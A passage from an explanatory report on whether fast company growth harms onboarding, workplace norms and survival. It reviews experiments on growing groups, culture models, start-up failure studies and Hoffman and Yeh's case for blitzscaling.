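| 205% | 3.67 | 70% |
| 275% | 3.46 | 76% |

Employees were happiest after a year in which about six in ten people would have been new, which suggests that a large newcomer share isn't bad in itself. The location of this peak is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 175% growth. Employees at a company that had nearly quadrupled were about as satisfied as those at one that had shrunk slightly. Bort and colleagues advise managers to pursue "moderate" growth, but their estimated peak is at more than doubling in a year, which few people would call moderate.

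The effect is small in any case. Going from 135% to 275% growth lowers predicted satisfaction by 0.28 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation between reviews. Adding the curve raised the share of variation the model explained from 41.3% to 41.4%.

Bort and colleagues coded the complaints in the reviews to find out what was going wrong. They expected fast hiring to overload managers, as Penrose's theory predicts, but complaints about incompetent or inexperienced managers didn't increase with staff growth, though they did increase when sales grew very fast. Bort and colleagues conclude that Penrose's limit may be less binding than she thought, partly because companies can now increase sales without hiring many people.

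Complaints about office politics, micromanagement, lack of support and a workforce skewed towards one sex or race did seem to increase with hiring. Bort and colleagues suggest that rushed hiring decisions can favour some groups over others. But the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and by their estimates these complaints would account for less than a tenth of the fall in satisfaction between 135% and 275% growth.

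Job satisfaction also doesn't show that onboarding is good, because an employee can enjoy the promotions and excitement of a growing company while learning the job badly. Bort and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people learned their jobs, or count mistakes or injuries. Their model also doesn't account for how long each reviewer had worked at the company. If people tend to be enthusiastic in their first few months, a company full of recent hires would get better ratings even if nobody had time to train them.

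## Do an organisation's norms survive fast growth?

Firms that grow fast differ from slow ones in many other ways, so the effect of speed is hard to isolate. Economists have therefore run experiments in which students play a game that goes best if everyone cooperates. The groups start small and reach the same final size by different routes. The game takes minutes to learn, so newcomers don't need skills or mentors. If one route leads to more cooperation than another, the reason is probably what the players have come to expect of each other.

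### A game that large groups lose

The minimum-effort game represents work that is only as good as its weakest part. Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, presented it to students as a report to which each of them contributed a section. In every round, each player privately chooses a number from 1 to 7, where a higher number means more effort. Weber gives the payoffs as a table, which this formula reproduces in dollars:

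**payoff = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (own number)**

Each player earns $0.90 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.30 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if anyone else chooses 1.

Nobody gains by slacking while the others work, because 7 is the best choice for anyone who is sure that everyone else will choose it, but it is hard to be sure. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.30. If the other players will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays better on average only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is more than half. In a pair, the partner only has to be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 12, each of the other 11 would have to be about 94% likely to do so.

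The results of experiments done before Weber's are consistent with this reasoning. By the fifth round, everyone was choosing 7 in 86% of the 37 pairs, 18% of the 27 groups of three and none of the ten groups of six. In all 14 groups of eight or more, at least one person was choosing 1. Groups that had fallen to the lowest level did not recover by playing more rounds.

Yet many large organisations coordinate well. Weber argued that this is because few of them started large. A small group can establish that everyone chooses 7, and people who join later can see this and do the same.

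### Growing a group from two to twelve

Weber tested this with 17 groups of 12 students. In five control groups, all 12 played from the start. The other 12 groups each began with two players, who had several rounds to settle down before others joined, almost always one at a time. In nine of these groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing what had happened in the earlier rounds.

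| How the group reached 12 players | Groups | Lowest number chosen in the fourth round with 12 players |
|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, and newcomers knew the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, and newcomers did not know the history | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The control group at 4 later fell to 1 too, so every group that started large or grew with uninformed newcomers ended at the lowest level. Five of the nine groups with informed newcomers were still above that level in their fourth round at full size, and in one of them everyone chose 7 in every round of the session.

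The other four groups with informed newcomers collapsed, three of them by the time they reached 12 players. So gradual growth with full information failed nearly half the time, even in conditions designed to make it work. When each group is counted as one observation, the differences between the groups with informed newcomers and the others also fall just short of statistical significance.

Across all the growing groups, the lowest number fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls came in a round when someone joined. In one group, players seemed to learn that the lowest number dropped by one whenever the group grew, and several began lowering their own numbers in advance. They had formed a norm about growth, and following it caused the drops they expected.

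The groups with informed newcomers had an advantage that few firms could copy. Their newcomers sat in the room while the others played, and the last to join had watched well over a dozen rounds before playing. In a firm, this would be like letting new employees observe for months before giving them any work.

### Does slower growth do better?

Weber's experiment compared growing with starting large, and informed newcomers with uninformed ones. It didn't compare fast growth with slow growth, because all the groups grew slowly. His claim about speed comes from a mathematical model, in which a player who is already in the group chooses according to this rule (before rounding to a whole number):

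**next choice = (1 − b) × own last choice + b × group's last minimum + random error**

Here b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people adjust to the group. The error represents their doubt about what others will do, and it shrinks as they gain experience together. An informed newcomer starts from a typical first-round choice and moves partway towards the group's last minimum, an adjustment that an uninformed newcomer can't make. Weber also assumes that the arrival of uninformed people makes everyone less certain, including those who have played from the start.

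The group's result is the lowest of these choices, so more people or more doubt will tend to lower it. Weber showed that if two groups admit only informed newcomers, the slower-growing one is more likely to have a high minimum in any given round. By slower he means that the group starts smaller, is never larger than the other and never adds more people at once than the other does. Part of its advantage comes from being smaller along the way. But what players do in one round affects the next, so some of the benefit can last after both groups reach full size.

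Weber also describes four sessions from a separate experiment in which one participant acted as a manager and decided when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again, added people more slowly and ended with groups of 12 at minimums of 6 and 7. Four sessions are little more than anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that people in charge of a group's growth don't necessarily foresee the danger.

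### All at once or one at a time

Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, tested speed directly. They also used a harder game, in which players do have a reason to slack. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by a factor m and divided it equally among the n players, so a player who put in g tokens earned:

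**20 − g + (m/n) × (total in the pot)**

In a group of six, the multiplier m was 2, so each token in the pot was worth two tokens to the group but only a third of a token to the person who gave it. A selfish player would therefore give nothing, even though each player would earn 40 if everyone gave everything. The multiplier was smaller in smaller groups, so a fully cooperative pair earned only about 26 each. A group that could keep its members cooperating therefore had good reason to grow.

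The 252 participants played in sets of six. After one round together, the two who had given most formed a pair and the other four formed another group for the next ten rounds. The pairs gave 15.9 tokens on average and the groups of four gave 5.4. The experimenters then announced how the four would join the pair. In the fast condition, all four joined in round 15. In the slow condition, one joined in each of rounds 15, 17, 19 and 21. Each condition had 14 sets of six. The table shows average contributions in the group that began as the pair.

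| Rounds | Stage | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 | The pair plays alone | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| 12–14 | The pair knows the plan, but nobody has joined | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| 15–20 | Newcomers join | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 21–26 | Both groups have six members | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| 27–36 | Both groups have six members | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Once both groups had six members, contributions were about 70% higher after slow growth than after fast growth. In rounds 21 to 26, newcomers gave an average of 8.9 tokens after slow growth and 4.8 after fast growth. The original two members gave an average of about 11.3 after slow growth and 7.6 after fast growth, inferred from the averages.

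Much of the fall in the original members' cooperation came before anyone joined. Pairs who knew that four people would arrive at once cut their contributions to 10.0, while those expecting one at a time hardly changed theirs. The pairs expecting four were already giving slightly less before the announcement, perhaps by chance, but the gap grew much larger afterwards. If the same happens in companies, a plan to triple headcount could weaken norms as soon as staff hear about it.

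These differences are large, but with only 14 sets in each condition they aren't certain. The comparison for rounds 21 to 26 has a p-value of 0.07 when each set counts as one observation, although regressions that use more of the data give stronger results. The fast groups had also been together longer by then, and cooperation usually fades over time in games like this. But timing doesn't explain the gap, because in each group's first six rounds at full size, which is a fairer comparison, the fast groups gave 6.0 and the slow groups 9.7.

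Even slow growth didn't preserve the original norm. By the last ten rounds, contributions in the slow groups had fallen to about 40% of what the pairs gave just before the announcement, compared with about 25% in the fast groups. Some of that decline would probably have happened without any growth, especially near the end of the game, but we can't tell how much because the experiment had no comparison groups that stayed at two people.

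Slow growth still left everyone better off. The original members' earnings rose from 25.2 tokens a round before the groups merged to 28.1 afterwards. After fast growth, their earnings fell slightly, from 24.7 to 23.9, even though the larger group could have earned far more. Newcomers gained under both plans, and they earned more than the original members because they gave less.

Ranehill and colleagues think slow growth works by protecting people's belief that others will give. Many people in these games will give if they expect others to. When one person joins a cooperative pair, everyone can still expect most of the group to cooperate. When four people with a history of giving little join at once, they outnumber the original pair. The experimenters also simulated their design 1,000 times using behaviour measured in an earlier study. Slow growth produced more cooperation in 579 runs and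 fast growth in 355, so this mechanism seems to favour slow growth but doesn't guarantee that it will do better.

### When members choose how fast to grow

In a third condition, members of the growing group voted in each round from 15 to 21 on how many people to let in, and newcomers could vote once they had joined. These groups at first grew about as fast as those in the slow condition, then largely stopped growing. Only three of the 14 groups reached six members, and the most common final size was three.

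Cooperation stayed high, with groups giving 10.6 tokens on average in rounds 21 to 26 and those that stopped at three giving 15.4. But small groups missed the gains from size, and average earnings were about as low as under fast growth. The groups that voted to grow to six earned the least, at 22.8 tokens a round, compared with 29.7 in the slow condition. The vote to grow probably wasn't the cause, because these groups were already less cooperative, giving only 5.5 tokens before the vote compared with 14.7 in the groups that later stopped at three.

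People who had recently joined were the most reluctant to admit others. They voted for further growth 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the original members, and the difference remained after allowing for how much each person had given in the first round.

This condition gives some support to Hoffman and Yeh, who argue that growing too cautiously also has drawbacks. A group that refuses to grow in order to protect its norms can end up no richer than one that grows too fast and damages them. However, groups that reached full size gradually did best, and the game had no rival who could win the market in the meantime. The case for blitzscaling depends on such a rival, so the experiment can't show whether beating one is worth the damage to norms.

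### A model of how culture spreads

Nobody in these games is in charge of maintaining the norm, but companies have managers who try to teach it. In 1991, the organisation researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a computer model of a firm's culture that includes the influence of managers. Its three parts are hiring, socialisation and turnover (Harrison and Carroll, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, 2021). The model tracks people as they enter and leave, along with how fast the firm grows and how selectively it hires. After someone joins, managers and peers both influence how well that person fits the culture, and the fit decays if nothing maintains it.

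Suppose each employee's fit with the culture is a number c between 0 and 1. A simplified version of the socialisation part is:

**change in c = a(1 − c) + p(average c − c) − dc**

The three terms are the effects of managers, peers and decay. Managers pull people towards a perfect fit of 1, peers pull them towards their colleagues' average, and decay pulls them towards 0. Peers make people more alike but don't raise the average, because their effects on people above and below it cancel out.

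In this version, fast growth weakens the culture but doesn't eliminate it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose newcomers arrive at the start of each year with a fit of 0.4, managers close 30% of each person's gap to 1 over the year, and decay removes 10% of the fit. If 10% of existing staff leave each year, the average fit settles at about 0.70 in a firm that isn't growing and 0.57 in one that triples every year. If the fast-growing firm then stopped growing and kept losing 10% of its staff each year, it would recover about four-fifths of the difference within three years.

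This result depends on managers influencing each employee as much as before, which Penrose's argument makes doubtful. If their influence fell by half, the average fit in the firm that triples every year would settle at 0.46, barely above the fit of newcomers when they arrive.

Selective hiring also matters more in a fast-growing firm. If newcomers arrived with a fit of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the long-run average would rise by about 0.10 in the firm that triples every year and by less than 0.03 in the one that isn't growing. But a fast-growing firm may also find it hardest to be selective.

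Harrison and Carroll's later simulations point in the same direction. They reasoned that a merger should depend on the same processes as ordinary cultural change, including growth rates, selective hiring and staff turnover (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2006). *Come Together*, their study of mergers, found that growth slowed the blending of two firms' cultures, while shrinking helped it. But both growing and shrinking merged firms took longer to recover culturally than firms of constant size, so any change in size may do some harm. As with the simulations of Brooks's law, these results depend on the model's assumptions, and a merger is different from hiring people one by one.

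The simulation and the experiments differ most over whether the damage lasts. In the simplified model, managers keep drawing people back towards the norm, so the culture recovers once hiring slows. In Weber's game, nothing draws people back, and a group that reaches the lowest level tends to stay there. A fast-growing firm's culture could recover or stay damaged, depending on whether its managers still hold to the old norms and have time to pass them on.

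### When a firm changes its founders' rules

A growing firm may also give up its old norms deliberately. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied what happened when young technology companies in Silicon Valley departed from their founders' ideas about how to employ people. They interviewed founders and current chief executives about what should keep people at the company, how it should choose them and how it should coordinate their work. Most of the coherent answers fell into five types:

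| Type | What keeps people there | What the firm hires for | What coordinates the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
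| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

Baron and colleagues had usable figures on staff turnover for 101 companies, mostly for 1991 to 1994. In their simplest regression, predicted turnover is about 7% a year where the current chief executive's answers matched the founder's on all three questions, and about 21% where they differed on all three. The paper reports a gap of only 3.9 percentage points because the model predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two predictions instead of squaring each prediction first. The association remained after they allowed for the company's size, age and changes of chief executive.

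Longer-serving staff seem to have left in larger numbers. For each answer that had changed, the share of employees with six months or less at the company was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years was nearly 5 points lower. This evidence is indirect, because Baron and colleagues couldn't observe who left. If the inference is right, companies lost the people most able to pass on the old norms. Among 54 companies with the necessary data, higher turnover was also followed by slower revenue growth.

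The study measures changes in how a company employs people, not how fast it hires. Headcount growth was associated with higher turnover in some versions of the analysis but not in others. Baron and colleagues also couldn't tell when each company had changed its approach, so high turnover might have caused some of the changes. They argue that this explanation fits several of the patterns poorly. For example, turnover was especially high in companies that had become autocracies, and a company trying to keep skilled engineers would be unlikely to make that change.

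Its relevance to fast growth depends on whether growth forces such changes, and Hoffman and Yeh's stages imply that it does. A firm that passes through them in two years instead of ten has to change its rules while more of the people who joined under the old ones are still there. If the changes also drive people out, they worsen the shortage of veterans. For a firm that doubles in a year, turnover of 21% instead of 7% would leave about a third more newcomers per longer-serving employee.

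The kind of change matters too. Moving to bureaucracy was less disruptive from the engineering model than from the star model, though only one company made the move from the star model. Companies founded as bureaucracies had fairly low turnover, perhaps because some founders had prepared for growth. One founder's first task as chief executive was to write the employee handbook, and she had systems in place for a much larger company. The company could grow without staff feeling that the original promises made to them had been broken.

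*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a follow-up on the same companies, argued that changing the founder's employment model does more damage than replacing the founder with an outsider. A new leader alone did not significantly raise the risk of failure, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). The risk depended on whether the company kept its original model after the change of leader.

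### How much can student groups tell us about firms?

A company of 3,000 people is very different from six students dividing tokens, but the difference in size may matter less than it seems. Employees learn most norms from the people they work with, and a team is often about as big as one of Weber's groups. The fast condition in Ranehill and colleagues' experiment also had a realistic share of newcomers. After four people joined a pair, 67% of the group was new, the same share as in a firm that triples in a year without losing anyone.

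Firms can also protect their norms in ways that the experiments deliberately excluded. Colleagues can talk and see who is slacking, and managers can reward good work or dismiss people. Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate, but Ranehill and colleagues cite other experiments in which punishing or excluding uncooperative people helped growing groups. They designed their own experiment for situations where nobody can reliably tell who has been cooperating, so its results may apply more to conduct that is hard to observe, such as taking care over work that nobody will check, than to visible conduct.

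The newcomers in that experiment were also the four people in each set who had given least, whereas most firms try to hire people who will cooperate. A firm that succeeds in this should suffer less from fast growth than these groups did. But the students joined a group of two with one simple norm, and they could see its average contributions. A new employee has to learn many norms, often from colleagues who are still learning them too.

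The experiments are most useful for showing that speed can damage cooperation by itself. In Ranehill and colleagues' study, the slow-growing and fast-growing groups reached the same size with people selected in the same way, and nobody needed training. Research on companies rarely allows such a clean comparison. The experiments are much less useful for deciding how fast a particular firm can safely grow, because there is no obvious way to convert rounds of a game into months at work. The slow groups tripled over seven rounds and the fast ones in one, but the results don't show whether tripling a company in a year is more like the slow growth or the fast.

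## Are firms that scale early or fast more likely to fail?

A blitzscaler might accept poor training and weakened norms if the company survives and wins its market. Researchers have used records of thousands of firms to compare survival rates, some by how soon a company starts to scale and others by how fast it grows. Start-ups that scale in their first year fail more often. Growth is mostly associated with survival. Very fast growers seem to do worse than moderate ones, but not clearly worse than firms that don't grow at all.

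### Starting to scale early

In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) treat a start-up's first job posting for a manager or salesperson as the start of scaling. Companies don't announce when they begin to scale, but they usually hire for these roles around then. The study used 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society.

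The average start-up began to scale after four years. Those that began within six to twelve months of founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, Knowledge at Wharton reports. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the other start-ups failed, 36% to 42% of the early scalers would. Lee and Kim found no sign that early scalers made up for this by finding a buyer or going public more often.

Lee and Kim see the timing of scaling as a trade-off between two risks. Commitment risk is the danger of hiring and building around an idea that turns out to be wrong, and it falls as the company learns from experiments. Imitation risk is the danger that a rival copies the idea, and it rises the longer the company waits. A company should therefore scale once another month of testing would reduce commitment risk by less than it would increase imitation risk. Lee and Kim conclude that commitment risk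 is usually the larger of the two for early scalers.

Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different customers and compares the results. A company whose sales team is already selling one version has less freedom to try another. But impatient founders may both hire early and dislike testing, in which case hiring early didn't cause the lack of tests.

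The link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users such as drivers and passengers. This surprised Lee and Kim, because people usually justify blitzscaling by pointing to platforms, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others, so the first to grow should win. Hoffman and Yeh could reply that a market with room for one winner will always produce many failures, but that would not explain why platforms that scaled early failed more often than those that waited.

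Start-ups that had no competitors when they entered a market tended to scale later than those in established markets. These start-ups may wait, despite having the most to lose from being copied, because nobody has yet shown what customers in the new market want.

Lee allows two exceptions. Early scaling may suit founders who want to ride a trend and sell the company within a couple of years. It may also suit markets where a company can gain an advantage only by monopolising them, though Lee doubts that many businesses operate in such markets.

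Lee and Kim's measure captures when a start-up begins scaling, but not how fast its headcount grows afterwards. A start-up that advertises for a salesperson in its eighth month and then hires two people a year counts as an early scaler, while one that waits four years and then triples its staff every year counts as a late scaler, although its newcomer share would be far higher. The result is therefore evidence against committing to an idea before product-market fit, which Hoffman and Yeh's usual sequence also avoids, but it isn't evidence that tripling headcount is dangerous.

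A start-up that waits to scale can still grow very fast. *Startups Best Off Building Business, Not Chasing Buzz*, from the Foster School of Business, describes a study in which Benjamin Hallen of the University of Washington and his co-authors traced six well-funded online fashion companies, in three matched pairs, over a decade. Only one company in each pair grew into a mature business, and those three had first worked out whether they could make money on each order.

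One of them, which the researchers call "StyleStar", sent customers clothes chosen with the help of stylists and algorithms. It avoided paid marketing and used waiting lists to limit growth while it tested its costs. Its counterpart, "StyleStuck", set aggressive sales goals and spent heavily on winning customers before it knew whether it could fill an order at a profit. It never became sustainably profitable, and its owners sold it at a discount. Six years after launch, StyleStar had thousands of employees and had gone public. Growing from 10 people to 2,000 in six years requires multiplying staff by about 2.4 every year, so StyleStar probably grew quickly once it stopped holding back.

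Six companies are too few to establish a rule. If only one company in each pair had a trait that didn't affect success, all three winners would still have it one time in eight by chance, and researchers comparing winners with losers can choose from many traits.

### The claim that 74% of start-ups fail from premature scaling

A much more famous figure is that 74% of high-growth internet start-ups fail because of premature scaling. It comes from *Startup Genome Report Extra on Premature Scaling* (Marmer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2011), which used data on more than 3,200 start-ups. Steve Blank, a well-known writer on start-ups whom the report lists as a supporter, repeated the figure that August in *It's Not How Big It Is* (2011). The technology news site GeekWire repeated it too. In 2025, DesignRush still used it in the headline of *Why 74% of High-Growth Startups Fail*, together with the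 phrase "hiring fast without structure".

The original claim covered more than hiring. Marmer and colleagues used machine learning to give each start-up an "actual stage", based on how customers had responded to its product. They also gave it a "behavioural stage" for each of five things it could control: customer acquisition, product, team, finances and business model. If any of the five was ahead of the actual stage, they counted the start-up as scaling prematurely. Their clearest example is a company that builds a team of 30 to 40 before it has any customers, but a company also counted if it wrote too much code, raised too much money or tried to maximise profit too soon.

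Marmer and colleagues' classification would also produce some of the difference they report between prematurely scaled start-ups and others, even if premature scaling did no harm. Gauthier (2011), in *Premature Scaling*, explains that a start-up's actual stage depends on measures such as its number of users and revenue. A start-up with few users therefore gets a low actual stage and is more likely to count as premature. Marmer and colleagues then report that no prematurely scaled start-up passed 100,000 users, and that 93% never earned more than $100,000 a month.

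The word "because" is hard to defend even on the report's own numbers. Marmer and colleagues classified about 70% of the start-ups in their data as premature. If the 74% means that 74% of failed start-ups had scaled prematurely, premature scaling was hardly more common among failures than among start-ups in general. The report also puts the overall failure rate at about 90%. These three figures imply that 95% of premature scalers fail, compared with 78% of other start-ups. Even if premature scaling caused the whole difference, most premature scalers would have failed anyway, and premature scaling would account for about 13% of failures rather than 74%.

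In the report, premature scalers had teams three times as big as those of other start-ups at the same stage. Start-ups that scaled properly took 76% longer to build their teams, which ended up 38% larger. These findings fit Lee and Kim's advice to wait, but Marmer and colleagues classified start-ups as premature partly because their teams were large for their stage. They also had a reason to stress the danger, since the report promotes their web application for checking whether a start-up is scaling prematurely.

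### How growth relates to survival

Early research suggested that any growth protects a young firm. *Too fast to live?* (Coad, Frankish and Storey, 2019) cites a 1989 American study in which about 40% of new small firms survived for six years. The survival rate was 65% among firms that added even one employee and 77.5% among fast growers. Part of this gap may come from timing, because a firm that closes after three months has had little time to hire anyone.

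Coad and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing firms' growth in one year with their survival in the next. They used Barclays Bank account records to follow 6,578 British businesses that started trading in the spring of 2004 for up to ten years. The businesses were mostly tiny, with median first-year sales of just under £40,000, and about half had closed by the end of their third year.

They ranked the firms by second-year sales growth and divided them into ten equal groups. Only 47% of the slowest group survived to the third year. Survival was highest in the seventh or eighth group from the bottom and somewhat lower in the top two, though still above average. The firm three-quarters of the way up the ranking had increased its sales by 43%, while those in the top group had more than doubled theirs.

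In regressions covering all the years, faster growth was associated with better survival among the slower-growing three-quarters of firms and worse survival among the fastest-growing quarter. Within that fastest quarter, a firm that tripled its sales had about 22% lower odds of surviving the next year than one whose sales grew by half, and about 2.5 times the odds of defaulting on its debts. Default is a clearer sign of failure than a closed bank account, which can also mean that the owner sold the business on good terms. Defaults were rare, at 3.5% of observations.

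When Coad and colleagues measured growth over three years instead of one, they no longer found any harm from growing fast. They suggest that short bursts of growth are more dangerous than long stretches. They also point out that the three-year comparison leaves out firms that grew fast for a year and then closed before the three years were up.

The study measures sales, and most new ventures have no employees when they start. Cash may be a bigger problem for them than training, since a firm with a large order has to pay its suppliers while it waits for the customer to pay, which often takes around 90 days. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether new hires overwhelm the people who should train them.

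In *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, Zhou and van der Zwan measured headcount using the Dutch business register for 1999 to 2012. Their data on one-year growth included more than nine million yearly records. In most of their analyses, the risk of closing fell as growth went from negative to modestly positive, then rose as growth increased further.

Their main comparison makes fast growth look worse than it may be, because it holds constant the size that firms ended up at. It compares, for example, two firms that now have 20 employees, one of which had only 10 a year ago. But a founder with 10 employees is choosing between staying at 10 and growing to 20. Larger firms close less often, so holding final size constant leaves out one of the main benefits of growing. Coad and colleagues criticise another study for the same thing, comparing it to testing whether beer affects driving while holding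 blood alcohol constant.

The table converts Zhou and van der Zwan's estimates into odds of closing relative to firms that stayed the same size or shrank by less than a tenth, whose odds are set to 1. The last column is approximate because it adds back the benefit of being larger, using their estimate of how closures fall with size.

| Change in headcount over one year | Odds of closing, same final size | Odds of closing, same starting size |
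|---|---|---|
| Shrank by more than half | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Level, or shrank by less than 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Grew by up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Grew by 20–30% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Grew by 40–50% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grew by 90–100% | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Grew by 100–150% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Grew by 150–200% | 1.03 | 0.74 |

Firms that grew modestly were the least likely to close in both columns. But a firm that more than doubled had about the same odds of closing as one whose size didn't change, or about a quarter lower odds if the two started at the same size. Zhou and van der Zwan also held starting size constant in one version of their analysis, which raised the point at which more growth becomes harmful from about 63% a year to about 92% on one measure.

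These figures can't be applied directly to a company with hundreds of staff. About 94% of the records come from firms with fewer than ten employees, and a one-person business doubles by hiring one person. Among firms with ten or more employees, the extra risk at high growth rates sometimes disappeared. Zhou and van der Zwan also left out growth above 200% a year, so the table doesn't cover firms that more than tripled in a year.

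Related Dutch studies reached different conclusions with other data and methods. *The risk of growing fast* (de Kok, Zhou and Hartog) found that growth stopped helping survival only at very high rates, which few firms reach. *Is there a risk of growing fast?* (Hartog, Zhou and colleagues) found that among growing firms, the rate of growth made no difference to the chance of closing. If fast hiring makes small firms more likely to close, the effect is probably modest, since it depends so much on how researchers measure it.

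The effect may also depend on employee turnover. Gjerløv-Juel and Guenther's *Early employment expansion and long-run survival* (2019) uses Danish records linking new firms to their employees to compare hiring in a firm's first few years with its survival from the sixth year on. Fast early growth was associated with better long-run survival only in firms with low turnover, and with worse survival in firms with high turnover.

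Their explanation, which draws on Penrose, is that departures cut short the time people need to learn to work together. Firms that grew fast early on also tended to lose more people later, especially key employees, which makes the benefits of fast growth harder to keep. But people also leave firms they expect to fail, so high turnover may be partly a symptom of trouble.

### Does fast growth cause the failures?

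Promising firms attract customers and investors, which lets them hire more people. This makes growth look safer than it is. But firms in trouble sometimes hire too, as when founders take on a salesperson to rescue a product that isn't selling. This makes early scaling look more dangerous than it is. Some founders also take more risks, such as relying on one big customer, which can lead to both fast growth and failure.

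A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that scaling early has no effect on survival. One start-up in five has a weak product and a 60% chance of failing, and the others have a 30% chance. Half of the weak start-ups scale early in the hope of fixing their sales, but only a fifth of the others do. About 42% of early scalers would then fail, compared with 34% of the rest. Early scalers would be 22% more likely to fail even though scaling early did no harm, and that difference is within the range Lee and Kim found.

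It would help to study growth that happened for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2024) examines what happens when investors suddenly have more money to spend. When the investors who usually back software companies in one city start investing more in the rest of the country, software companies in that city will probably get more money too, and not because they have become more promising. Bai used this pattern to predict funding for each industry in each American metropolitan area. The data cover about 39,000 venture-backed start-ups and more than 700,000 of their college-educated workers from 2003 to 2018.

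Start-ups that got their first funding in a venture capital boom were more likely to fail. When venture capital in a local market doubled, employment at start-ups there rose by 39% and the number of people leaving them rose by 44%. People who joined when funding had doubled were 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave within two years, compared with an average likelihood of about 41%. Acquisitions and stock market listings didn't explain the extra departures.

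This is better evidence that plentiful funding causes unstable jobs than that fast hiring does. Bai measured how much funding reached a whole local market, not how fast each company grew. When funding is plentiful, investors may also back riskier companies, which would fail more often even if they hired slowly.

### Costs that failure rates leave out

Working at a company can harm people or give them useful experience, whether or not the company survives. Bai followed workers after they left and found that the effects varied by occupation. People in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs who joined when funding had doubled advanced about 15% less in seniority over the next five years, which put them roughly nine months behind. People in business and management jobs were much less affected, probably because their skills were less tied to a particular technology.

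Failure rates also leave out how much successes are worth. Lee and Kim found that early scalers were no more likely to find a buyer or go public, but a small sale and a listing worth billions both count as one successful exit. An investor with shares in fifty companies may reasonably accept more failures for a chance at one enormous success. Employees usually have only one job at a time, so they can't spread the risk.

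## When does blitzscaling pay, and what do its critics say?

A strategy that often fails can still be worth trying if the prize is big enough. Hoffman and Yeh argue that efficiency hardly matters to a company that wins its market and is "completely irrelevant" to one that loses.

Suppose a company will finish either first or second in its market. Winning is worth V₁, coming second is worth V₂, and blitzscaling costs an extra C but raises the chance of winning by Δ. It pays on average if:

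**Δ × (V₁ − V₂) > C**

If winning is worth $10 billion, second place is worth nothing and blitzscaling wastes $1 billion, blitzscaling only has to raise the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points to pay off. If second place is worth $4 billion, it has to raise the chance by about 17 points. The argument therefore depends on how much more first place is worth than second. It also depends on what rivals do, because two companies that both blitzscale may each spend the $1 billion and end up with the same chances as before.

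### The conditions

In *The pioneers of Silicon Valley’s fast culture on how to grow quickly*, Hoffman and Yeh describe four factors that make blitzscaling possible and two problems that can block it. The table restates all six as conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | Hoffman and Yeh's example |
|---|---|---|
| A big market | The company needs room to grow | Amazon, which can sell almost anything |
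| Distribution | It needs a cheap way to reach customers | Dropbox, whose users recruited other users |
| High gross margins | What is left of each sale after direct costs pays for growth | Amazon's cloud business, which charges less than it could |
| A lasting advantage | The leader has to stay ahead once others copy it | eBay, where buyers attract sellers and sellers attract buyers |
| Product-market fit | Customers who don't much want the product will leave | Groupon, which grew fast but couldn't keep them |
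| An organisation that can expand | More customers usually require more staff | Blitzscalers that grow 10% a month, or even a week |

Lasting advantage usually comes from network effects, such as when a platform becomes more useful with each new user. Brightmail, which made spam filters, had good margins and distribution but no network effects and too few potential customers. Hoffman and Yeh consider it a good business that wasn't worth blitzscaling.

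The last condition is hard to meet. A company that grows 10% a month has 3.1 times as many people after a year, so at least 68% of them joined that year. At 10% a week, it would have 142 times as many. Hoffman and Yeh think it helps to be near people who have managed such growth before. Twitter could hire an experienced executive from Google, while Tumblr, in New York, had few such executives nearby and sold itself to Yahoo for $1 billion. Twitter's value peaked at nearly $37 billion, though Hoffman and Yeh admit that luck may have played a part.

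Hoffman and Yeh also warn that most attempts at blitzscaling will fail. They compare uncontrolled growth to cancer and describe how Oracle nearly went bankrupt around 1990 because it concentrated on sales while its technology and finances fell behind. They say people who mainly want a sound business that lasts for decades should grow more slowly. A company that does blitzscale should stop only when its competitors can no longer catch up, according to McKinsey's *Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh share four ways to 'blitzscale' your business*.

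### How a firm can win the market and lose money

Even a firm that benefits from being large can lose money by growing too fast. *Getting Big Too Fast* (Sterman, Henderson and colleagues, 2007) shows this with a computer model of two firms selling a new durable product, such as a camcorder.

Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. The first is a learning curve. A firm that makes more units learns to make them more cheaply, so it can cut its price, win more customers and gain still more experience. In the standard settings, costs fall by 30% each time the firm's total output to date doubles. After d doublings:

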